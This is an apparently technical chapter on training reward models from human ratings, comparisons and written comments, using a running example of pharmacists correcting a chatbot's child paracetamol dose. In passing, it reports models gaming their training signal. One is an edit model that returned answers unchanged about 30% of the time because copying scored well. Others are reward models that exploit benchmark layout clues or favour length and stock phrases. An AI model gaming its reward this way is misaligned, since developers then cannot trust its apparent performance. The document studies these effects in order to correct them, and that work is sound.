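In 2024, Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for the same answers to find out which make the better reward model. Their dataset has about 10,000 prompts, each with two answers. Three to five annotators first rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Annotators also chose the better answer, said how much better it was and wrote a justification. The team trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of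 2,985 tasks, each with a good answer and a worse one. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the reward model prefers the good answer, averaged over four categories.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Squared error, all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Squared error, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
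| Squared error on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same combination with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7, effectively a tie. When the team later removed 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark and retrained the 93.7 model, its score changed by 0.4, more than the gap between the two methods. The team also chose the learning rate and the saved version of each model by its RewardBench score, which makes small differences even less trustworthy. The combination's score of 94.1 includes a gain from extrapolation, which moves the network's weights further in the direction that the second stage of training moved them.

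A better argument for collecting both is that the comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of pairs. On a five-point scale, two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly clearer. Some of these preferences may be due to chance, because annotators could not declare a tie and the team kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair. Even if five annotators had each picked a slight preference at random, at least three would have preferred the same answer.

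Training results support the idea more directly. In the second stage, the team replaced the real comparisons with pairs made from the ratings, in which the answer with the higher rating won. The score after the first stage alone was 93.0. Real comparisons raised it to 93.7, but the converted ratings left it at 92.9. The difference was larger when the team trained a chatbot by direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers, the original chatbot had a win rate of 38.1%. Training on real comparisons raised this to 40.4%, while training on converted ratings lowered it to 32.6%.

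*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later project also from Nvidia, stopped using RewardBench because the best models scored above 95%. The benchmark also contained unintended clues to the correct answers. In its mathematics tasks, for example, correct answers appeared in a box and wrong ones after the heading "Answer", so a reward model could succeed by recognising the layout.

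Benchmarks of this type also miss one advantage of ratings. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that these benchmarks test whether a model picks the best answer, not whether its scores are well calibrated. He suspects that the focus on pairs has led developers to overlook the benefits of continuous scores. A reward model could pass such a test while scoring an answer that recommends a fatal dose only slightly lower than one that recommends a safe dose.

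Because the methods tied, the pharmacists can give whichever kind of feedback suits the conversation. Most of their conversations contain one answer to each question, which suits ratings and ordinal regression. Where the chatbot can offer two answers to the same question, the panel could rate both and then say which is better.

### Lenient and strict pharmacists

So far, the 4 has been a fact about the answer, but it also depends on who gave it. A simple model of this is

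score = quality + rater offset + noise

The offset is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a strict one. The noise covers everything that varies from one rating to the next.

Suppose Pharmacist 4 and Pharmacist 12 both rate the same three answers. One answer gives the adult dose limit, one is correct but vague, and one is correct and clear.

| | Adult limit | Vague | Clear | Average | After centring |
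|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Pharmacist 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |

One pharmacist gives the worst answer a 3, and the other gives the best answer a 3. A reward model trained on both pharmacists' raw scores would learn that a dangerous answer can be as good as a clear one. Centring the scores, which means subtracting each rater's average, removes this problem, and the two pharmacists' scores then agree on every answer.

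Now suppose the same six ratings came about differently. Pharmacist 12 gave 1, 2 and 3 to three answers from the March version of the chatbot, and Pharmacist 4 gave 3, 4 and 5 to three answers from the June version. The two pharmacists are equally strict, and the June version is two points better. Centring again turns both sets of ratings into −1, 0 and 1, which removes the improvement from the data.

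The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish the two situations, because each average is the sum of a quality and an offset. Knowles (2021) raises the same objection to z-scores in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, an analysis of a yearly machine translation contest. A z-score is the raw score minus the rater's average, divided by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, a measure of their spread. A translation's z-score therefore depends on which other translations the rater happened to score. In her example, a translation with a raw score of 50 has a z-score of 0 when the same rater's other scores are 25, 50 and 75. Its z-score is 0.39 if the others are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100.

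The solution is to have raters score some of the same answers. If Pharmacist 12 also rated the three June answers and gave them 3, 4 and 5, the improvement would be real. If she gave them 1, 2 and 3, Pharmacist 4 would be the more lenient rater. In practice, ratings are noisy, so three shared answers are too few. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1, 30 shared answers are enough to estimate the difference between two pharmacists' offsets to within about half a point.

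It also helps to have the same pharmacist rate both versions' answers to a question. Her offset is then in both scores and cancels when developers subtract one from the other. It also has no effect on preference pairs made from one rater's scores, but it can distort pairs that combine two raters' scores. In the first table, Pharmacist 4 gave the vague answer a 4 and Pharmacist 12 gave the clear one a 3, so a pair made from those scores would favor the vague answer.

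*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested such designs on nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller studies from these data and checked whether the studies ranked translation systems in the same order. They strongly recommend giving one rater every system's translation of the same text. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because these helped most in studies that had assigned raters poorly, against their other advice.

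### Offsets that vary

A single offset per rater cannot describe every habit. Some people avoid the ends of the scale, so their 2 may mean what another person's 1 means, while their 4 matches another's 5. The many-facet Rasch model, which came from educational testing, can handle this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

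log( Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ ) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side compares the probability of a rating k with the probability of the rating just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how demanding the criterion is, ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the rater's threshold between the two ratings. The model is a form of ordinal regression in which each rater has their own thresholds.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given OpenAI's summaries of news articles. T5 was the best automatic system in the raw averages, but after the correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Rater effects can therefore be large enough to change a ranking, though no independent measure of quality confirms that the new ranking is right. The researchers also fitted the model to each system separately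 because they could not estimate a version that included the systems as another factor, and this makes comparisons between systems less reliable.

*VetScore* (2026) uses the same kind of model for a task similar to the pharmacists'. Annotators judged how much harm each claim in an answer to a veterinary question could do, and the model estimated each claim's potential for harm and each annotator's severity on one scale. One annotator stood out. In a panel of 20, such an annotator supplies a twentieth of the ratings, so developers have good reason to check for unusual annotators before training on the ratings.

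Severity may also depend on the subject or change over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the common assumptions that a rater is equally severe with everyone and that the order of the ratings makes no difference. A pharmacist from a children's ward might be strict about children's doses and relaxed about everything else. If so, subtracting her overall average would leave her scores too low for children's doses and too high for everything else. Estimating a separate offset for each subject would fix this, but it requires more shared answers in every subject.

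An offset that everyone shares does much less damage. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted 25% to 100% of the labels by one level, their models' average score on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They explain that the learned thresholds adjusted to compensate for the shift.

### Two companies, two patterns of scores

Groups of raters can differ the way individual pharmacists do. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia hired annotators through two companies. Scale AI's annotators compared answers to general, scientific and coding questions, and Translated's compared answers in languages other than English. Both groups used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Scale AI's judgements peaked near −2 and 2. Translated's had a single peak near 0, which means its annotators more often saw little difference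 or disagreed about which answer was better.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the two answers differed less. Most of these prompts dated from before April 2023, when chatbots were weaker and people may have asked them simpler things.

Other details of the two Nvidia projects give conflicting evidence. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also used comparisons from Scale AI's annotators, and those formed a single peak near 0, so the company's annotators did not always give strong judgements. Its prompts and the multilingual ones both came from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, which suggests that the prompts made the difference. But the later project's coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's judgements on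 those formed two peaks.

Both groups' averages were already close to 0, so centring would not help, but their spreads differ. The standard deviation was 1.70 for the multilingual judgements and between 1.92 and 2.06 for the others. The scaled loss gives stronger judgements more weight, so a typical multilingual pair would influence the reward model less than a typical coding pair. Dividing each company's judgements by their standard deviation would even this out. This would be sensible if the companies' habits caused the difference, but if the multilingual answers really were closer in quality, it would exaggerate small differences between them. Developers could find out which explanation is right by having both companies judge the same few hundred pairs.

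## What a comment says and how it becomes training data

Developers can turn a written comment into training data in two main ways. They can reduce it to a label, such as "points out an error", and train a reward model on the label. Or they can have a person or a language model rewrite the answer as the comment asks, and train on the rewrite. A comment that names a fault without giving the correction suits the first method better, so it helps to sort comments by what they contain.

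### Seven kinds of comment

| Kind | A pharmacist's example | What a learner may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Names a fault | "the dose limit is for adults and I asked about a child" | 4 g is wrong here, but the right limit is still unknown |
| Supplies the correct fact | "for a six-year-old it is 1 g in 24 hours" | An answer to this question that gives a limit should give 1 g |
| Asks for a change | "put the liver warning first" | This answer would be better with the warning first, and others may not be |
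| States a general rule | "always match the limit to the patient's age" | Every answer about doses should do this |
| Expresses a personal taste | "I'd rather have bullet points" | This pharmacist would rate a list higher, and her colleagues may not |
| Praises | "clear and correct" | The answer deserves a high reward, but no single part of it stands out |
| Concerns something outside the answer | "the page took ages to load" | Nothing about the answer |

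The wording of a comment doesn't always make clear which kind it is. "Give the dose in millilitres" could be a request about one answer, a rule for all liquid medicines or one pharmacist's habit. A comment can also mix kinds. The pharmacist's original comment began with praise ("right interaction") and then named a fault.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a test for how widely a comment should apply. A language model splits each message into separate points and labels each one. A point is a Fix if every fully acceptable answer to the original question would have to satisfy it, in which case the chatbot should change its default behaviour. If only some acceptable answers satisfy it, the point is a Spec, a refinement that suits some situations. Points that are vague, contradictory or about something else are Null, and the chatbot learns nothing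 from them. The child's dose limit is a Fix, the bullet points are a Spec and the loading time is Null. Praise alone would also be Null because it gives the chatbot nothing to change, although it is still evidence for a high reward.

The small open model Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points in real users' messages as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. Li and colleagues used the sorted points to train another model, Ministral3-14B, and its average score on MemoryBench, a test of learning from past feedback, rose from 49.8 to 53.2. The score reached only 50.7 when they hid the original question from the model that sorted the points, and 51.3 when they classed each message as a whole.

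Users rarely correct a chatbot unprompted. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) report that one of them found 101 pieces of feedback in 223 conversations between users and chatbots. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 cases, asked for clarification in 24, said only that the answer was wrong in 13, and praised it in 9. In the other 18, they said what the error was or how to fix it.

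Raters write more when they are required to. For Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3*, 2025) required two to ten sentences on each answer, and the comments averaged 438 characters. A checklist of common faults can sort some of the feedback in advance. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that annotators on the related HelpSteer3-Preference project used yes-or-no labels to mark whether an answer contained incorrect information, lacked key information or repeated itself. The pharmacists' form could have boxes for "wrong for this patient" and "missing warning", with the comment box left for details.

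### When the comment and the rating disagree

Suppose a pharmacist rates an answer 5 out of 5 but comments, "gives a child the adult limit". She may have thought that 1 was the best score. She may have rated the clear explanation and saved the error for the comment, or typed the comment under the wrong answer. The developers can check the last possibility in the transcript. If the answer does give a child the adult limit of 4 g, the complaint is correct, and training on the 5 would raise the reward for a dangerous dose. The developers should ask her what she meant. If they can't, keeping the comment and leaving out the rating is safer.

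A comment can also show that a low rating is a mistake. A 1 with the comment "clear, correct, nothing to add" suggests that the rater read the scale backwards. If her other ratings show the same pattern, the developers can reverse them all.

A language model can find comments that contradict their ratings by reading each comment without its rating and estimating the rating it implies. Wang and colleagues allowed a simpler check by requiring each comment to start by saying that the response was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. These five phrases match a five-point scale, so a program could flag a rater who wrote "perfectly helpful" but chose 2.

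A mismatch between a rating and its comment is a reason to check the record, but it isn't always a mistake. Although a rating of 1 with the comment "misspells the medicine's name" may seem harsh, the misspelling could lead a parent to buy the wrong product. The rating shows how serious the pharmacist thinks the fault is, which the comment doesn't, so deleting every mismatch would remove some of the most informative records.

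Agreement between a rating and its comment doesn't prove that either is correct, because both come from the same person. A pharmacist who misremembers the limit will give a correct answer a low rating and a matching comment. Comparing raters can expose such mistakes. Wang and colleagues collected three to five comments on each answer and kept the three whose verdicts agreed most, because outliers in their early data tended to be mistaken. But that rule could discard a correct comment. Four pharmacists might admire the explanation while the fifth notices that the patient is a child. When a comment names an error that can be looked up, the developers should check it before discarding the comment.

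### Labels from users' follow-up messages

Peng and colleagues took the first route on a large scale to train WildReward, the ordinal reward model described earlier. They started with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and treated each user's next message as a comment on the answer before it. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, the language model gpt-oss-120b classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers read 200 of the messages by hand. About 86% of the neutral ones were unrelated new requests, and the rest were follow-up questions that might imply approval.

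For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted the messages into five categories. The examples below imagine a parent's reply to the paracetamol answer.

| Category | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's useless" | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked about a child, not an adult" | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "What about ibuprofen?" | None |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful, does it apply to cough syrup too?" | 3 |
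| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thank you" | 4 |

The levels measure how the user reacted, not how bad the answer was. For example, a polite correction of a dangerous dose gets a 2, while an angry complaint about the chatbot's tone gets a 1.

Clear approval was scarce, so Peng and colleagues searched the neutral messages for more. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and was close to it in meaning, as measured by the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, with a threshold of 0.6. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive set by 29%. Without these examples, the smaller version of WildReward scored two points lower in both chat and mathematics on the RM-Bench benchmark. The direct evidence for the relabelling is weaker, because they checked only 20 cases. Of these, 90% supported it, which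 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

The researchers also corrected 572 complaints about justified refusals, then dropped every message that was still neutral. This left 186,000 examples, each with the conversation, the answer and a level from 1 to 4.

One instruction weakens the link between these levels and the users. When a message was unclear, the prompt allowed gpt-oss-120b to assess the answer itself, and to label a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. It probably did so often, given the size of the positive set. If 12,310 examples were a 29% increase, there were about 42,000 positive examples before, against some 130,000 negative ones. The ratio was therefore about one positive to three negatives, compared with one to 17 in the first sample. A label produced this way is a language model's critique. If the model overlooked the child's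 age, it would label the 4 g answer as positive engagement even though no parent had expressed approval.

A later check found that many of the reactions were hard to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used another model, Qwen3-32B, to relabel 30,000 of them. Qwen3-32B labeled about half as unclear, although the dataset was meant to exclude unclear messages. On the rest, it agreed with the original labels 81% of the time on whether the user was satisfied. Kongsilp also trained a small model mainly on the original labels. That model classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with more than 90% confidence.

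### How WildReward compares

Peng and colleagues compared the larger version of WildReward, which has 8 billion parameters, with eight conventional reward models of up to 70 billion parameters. The right-hand column gives the best conventional score on each test, so its scores come from several models. All scores are percentages.

| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
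| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward trailed on five of the seven tests, and on RewardBench it beat only one of the eight models. It led on the other two, which depend most on getting facts right. It was seven points ahead on the hard level of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the correct answer when style and length favor a wrong one. That is encouraging for the pharmacists, because the paracetamol answer was fluent but wrong.

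Peng and colleagues attribute the lead to users, who complain about answers that are long but incorrect. The lead could also come from the labelling model's judgements of correctness, or from the base model, since WildReward builds on Qwen3 and most of the other reward models build on older Llama and Gemma models. A fair test would train the same base model on both kinds of data.

WildReward also worked as a training signal when the researchers used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by online DPO. In this method, the policy writes eight new answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest reward scores form a preference pair. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, was used to choose the pairs. When the policy wrote all its answers before training began, WildReward raised the average only to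 58.6.

### Rewriting the answer

A satisfaction level of 2 records that the user corrected something, but the correction itself is lost. Rewriting the answer can preserve it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed an early method of this kind, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). They tried it on summaries of Reddit posts, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. One round has four steps:

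1. A model summarises a post.
2. A person comments on the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five new versions. It then answers yes-or-no questions about whether each version is an improvement that takes in the comment. The version with the highest average probability of "yes" wins.
4. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the policy will write the winning version when it sees only the post.

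In the paracetamol case, step 3 would produce five answers, ideally stating the child's limit. Step 4 would train the chatbot to give the best one when a parent asks the original question. The input in step 4 doesn't include the comment, so the chatbot learns to get the answer right on the first attempt. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that later methods such as ALT keep the comment in the input during training, which teaches the model how comments lead to corrections.

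Scheurer and colleagues trained each model on up to 5,000 posts. People ranked each model's summaries against ones written by humans. The table shows how often they ranked the model's summary higher.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on those first summaries | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on rewrites (ILF) | 31.3% |
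| ILF, with a reward model choosing among 64 samples | 50.8% |

ILF beat fine-tuning on the unimproved summaries by four points, but each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so chance could explain part of that lead. The reward model in the last row learned from comparisons, not comments. When it chose among 64 summaries from the model in the first row, it beat ILF alone. The 50.8% result comes from a separate evaluation with different comparison summaries. It shows that combining the two kinds of feedback could match human writers, but most of the improvement over ILF's 31.3% came from the comparisons and the extra samples.

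In a second experiment, people preferred the rewrites to the first summaries 59.4% of the time when the model rewrote without a comment, and 63.9% of the time when it had the comment. Choosing the best of five rewrites raised this to 69.1%. Even then, only 57.4% of the rewrites addressed the comment's main point. Current models follow such comments more reliably, but they can still fail if the comment says only that something is wrong and the model doesn't know the correct fact.

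### An original and its rewrite as a preference pair

ILF trains the policy directly and produces no reward function. To get one, developers can label the rewrite as better than the original and train a reward model on such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. This can work very well when the rewrite changes only what was wrong.

To see why, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ lists properties such as the answer's length, its tone and whether the dose suits the patient. If y is the original, y′ the rewrite and Δ the rewrite's lead in reward, one training step changes the weights in proportion to

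(1 − σ(Δ)) · (φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y))

Features that the two answers share cancel out in the comparison. If the rewrite only changes 4 g to 1 g, training changes only the weights for features of the dose. The correct warning about the liver appears in both answers, so it isn't penalized, whereas a rating of 2 for the whole answer would count against it. A neural network also adjusts its features as it learns, but it benefits from close pairs for the same reason.

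The same formula shows how a pair can mislead the reward model. If the rewrite corrects the dose but is also 100 words longer and opens with an apology, the model learns to reward length and apologies along with the right dose. If the rewrite leaves the 4 g in place, the dose cancels and the model learns only from whatever else changed. If the rewrite replaces 4 g with another wrong figure, the model learns to prefer one wrong dose to another.

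Such side effects are common. Li and colleagues warn that models tend to over-edit, for example by changing the organisation and style of an answer while correcting one fact. Wang and colleagues found that a chatbot asked to edit its own answer sometimes began with "Here's the edited response:". A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour that phrase. The method of choosing the rewrite can also add a bias. When Scheurer and colleagues tested ways to pick one of the five versions, people preferred the longest version to a random one in 65.0% of cases, but preferred the version chosen by yes-or-no questions to a random one in only 56.0%. Picking the longest would have looked like the better method, but every training pair would then have favoured longer answers.

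A perfect edit can still leave the reason for the change unclear. From the paracetamol pair, the reward model could learn that the limit must suit a child, or that a lower limit is always better. If every rewrite lowers a dose, the data fit both explanations, so the developers also need pairs in which the chatbot gave an adult the child's limit and the rewrite raised it. Comments about taste cause a different problem, because a rewrite with bullet points is better only for the pharmacist who asked for them.

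Users can create a pair without commenting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that when a user rephrases a request, the second answer may be better than the first. But if the parent adds the child's age only in the second message, the first answer may have been reasonable given what the chatbot knew. Finding such messages automatically is also error-prone. Their method, which used the language model Mixtral, flagged 134 pieces of feedback, of which 58 matched the 101 found by hand.

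The pharmacists could prevent most of these errors by approving each rewrite before it enters a pair. A program can highlight the changed words, so they would usually have to check only a line or two.

### Models that comment and edit

For HelpSteer3, people wrote both the comments and the rewrites. The dataset has comments on 81,642 answers, and a separate group of annotators edited 14,461 answers to follow the comments. The editors did not receive answers that most commenters had called perfectly helpful, because those needed no changes, or not helpful, because those needed to be rewritten from scratch. Wang and colleagues then trained a feedback model to write comments like the annotators' and an edit model to revise answers to follow comments.

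About 30% of the time, the edit model returned the answer unchanged even though the comments described clear problems. It had learned to copy because a good edit keeps most of the original text, so copying the answer predicts most of the words correctly. To correct this, the team trained a reward model on preference pairs that ranked a good edit above either an unchanged copy or a bad edit. The bad edits came from annotators who had ignored the comments and changed what they disliked. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the edit model stopped returning exact copies.

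The two models can improve an answer before the user sees it. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, they raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8. Nvidia's stronger Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct rose only from 85.0 to 87.0. To test whether the comments mattered, the team trained another edit model without them. It scored 84.5 with the Nemotron model, compared with 86.4 for a matching edit model that had comments. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has easier prompts, the edit model without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Comments may help most with hard questions, although the margins of error on Arena Hard were about ±1.5 points.

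Edited answers can also serve as training data. The team ran a larger version of the system, with more drafts and more comments, on about 22,000 prompts and fine-tuned models on the results. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard without any editing at answer time. Much of that gain may come from imitating the stronger Nemotron model, which wrote the first drafts. Nemotron itself rose from 85.0 to 88.4 after training on the edited answers, which is a better measure of what the comments and edits added.

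### Critiques within reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues combine rewriting with reinforcement learning. The policy answers a prompt, another model critiques the answer, and the policy tries again with the critique added to its input. The aim is to improve the first attempt, because users will not supply a critique of each one.

Their first method, self-distillation, trains the policy to give the second answer to the original prompt, much as ILF does. It also uses a reward to weight each example:

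A = R(x, y₁) − b

R(x, y₁) is the reward for the second answer, and b is the average reward of the first answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts, two of them correct, and the critiques help it get all eight right. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, b is 0.25 and each of the second answers gets a weight of 0.75. The usual choice for b, the average reward of the second answers, would be 1 here, so every weight would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the six answers it had corrected.

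In the second method, feedback modelling, the policy also learns to predict the critique. Training adds a loss equal to the negative log probability that the policy assigns to the critique. A chatbot that can predict "this is the adult limit" has to represent the difference between a child's dose and an adult's, even if it has never earned a reward for a correct answer.

The researchers tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table compares the quality of the model's first attempts after training with each method and after standard reinforcement learning on the reward alone.

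| Task | Reward alone | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored from 1 to 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large for puzzles and stories and small for mathematics, where the training and test problems came from different collections. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both tasks they tried.

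Both methods still need a reward for every answer, so the pharmacists' chatbot would need a reward model alongside them. The critiques came from a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, and people's comments are often less useful. Li and colleagues assessed whether feedback was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified the problem. Messages from simulated users met all four criteria in 97.0% of tasks, but real users' messages did so in only 50.4%.

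### Training on the comment itself

A more recent method needs neither a label nor a rewrite. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the original answer. The score for the word in position i is

Aᵢ = log( π(yᵢ | x, c) / π(yᵢ | x) )

where c is the user's message, and both probabilities also take account of the words before yᵢ. Training makes words with negative scores less likely and words with positive scores more likely. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for YES or NO only, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The complaint lowers the scores of the unnecessary words.

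Suppose the model gave the "4" in the paracetamol answer's "4 g" a probability of 0.8 before reading the pharmacist's comment and 0.1 after. The "4" would score −2.1. If the comment left the probability of "doctor" unchanged, that word would score zero. The comment would thus lower the chance of the wrong dose without affecting the advice to see a doctor, and nobody would have to mark the faulty passage.

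Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model also improved on the other four tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The researchers suggest that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret the user's message.

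Results also depend on which part of the message the model learns from. When Li and colleagues applied the method to whole messages, Ministral3-14B scored 48.7 on MemoryBench, down from 49.8 before training. A version that used only the Fix points, and penalised other changes in behaviour, scored 51.4. In the pharmacist's comment, the Fix is the dose for a child. Even then, the comment gives only the direction of the correction, so a chatbot that doesn't know the limit for a six-year-old could learn to avoid 4 g and still give another wrong dose.

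## Whether comments make a reward model better

The case for asking the pharmacists to write comments as well as give ratings rests on three claims:

1. In a comment, a rater states why an answer is good or bad.
2. A model could not work out that reason from transcripts and ratings alone.
3. Training can pass the reason into the reward function.

If all three hold, comments should improve a reward model. To be worth collecting, they would still have to improve it more than the extra ratings the pharmacists could have given in the same time.

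The first claim holds for only some comments. A comment like "The dose limit is for adults" gives a reason, unlike "not great". Longer comments can also contain padding. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split the comments in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset into separate points and drop the generic remarks. They kept only cases with three to seven points for their benchmark, because they found that comments with more or fewer were often poor.

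### Whether a model could find the fault alone

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested something close to the second claim. They used Gemini 3 Flash to plant four kinds of errors in OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard questions, producing 2,000 faulty answers. One kind removed an essential detail. In their example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. The paracetamol answer similarly omits that its limit is correct only for adults.

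A language model then revised each faulty answer, with or without a remark about the error. The table shows how often a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged that the error was gone.

| What the revising model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

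The two middle rows come from a subset of 400 answers. For Qwen3-8B, the figures are lower in the paper's text (42.7% without a remark and 77.9% with the full remark) than in its table, but the gap between the two conditions is similar.

The larger model fixed most of the planted errors without help, so the second claim is false for those errors. Telling either model only that the answer was wrong, which is the closest thing here to a low rating, helped about a third as much as giving it the full correction. The pharmacist's comment on the paracetamol answer belongs in the third row because she named the error without giving the right limit.

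Remarks from real users also helped. On 1,000 of them, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89%, about twice its gain on the planted errors. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%, a slightly smaller gain than on the planted errors. These figures are less reliable because Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions matched a human annotator's well on the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real remarks (0.24). Gemini was also checking whether the revision did what the user had asked, and only one of the two had been written with that request in view.

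In one part of the experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognise the better answer, as a reward model must, though they did not train a reward model. They used only cases in which the revision written with the remark had removed the error and the other revision had not. Gemini preferred the corrected revision in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors from the larger model, but in only 34% of those with real errors. It tended to favour changes of style over corrections of content.

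They then had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, with exactly one correct revision in each pair. It chose the correct one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment. So a model is more likely to miss an error when scoring if it can't find that error when revising. A reward model built on the same language model would probably start with the same weakness, which would be hard to fix with critiques from that language model. For the same reason, studies that use language models as judges may understate how much comments contribute.

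Models also give different reasons from people. Wang, Liu and colleagues had 19 language models compare pairs of answers from HelpSteer3 and list their five main reasons. Even the best model recovered only about 40% of the points the annotators had made. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two people's reasons overlap, since they would not list the same faults either. A model may also detect a fault but leave it out of its top five.

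These tests don't rule out that a model could learn the reasons from many ratings. The models had a transcript and at most one verdict on it, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of ratings. To find out whether comments add anything to that many ratings, researchers have to train reward models with and without comments.

### Training a reward model to write justifications

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues tried the most direct method. They trained a model to read the prompt and both answers, then reproduce the annotator's justification, followed by a sentence stating which answer was better. They trained another version to output only the number of the better answer. Both started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same set of about 6,700 pairs. The table gives their scores on RewardBench and its four categories.

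| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| The same, with one justification per pair instead of up to three | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| The same, without copies that swap the two answers | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
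| Number of the better answer only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
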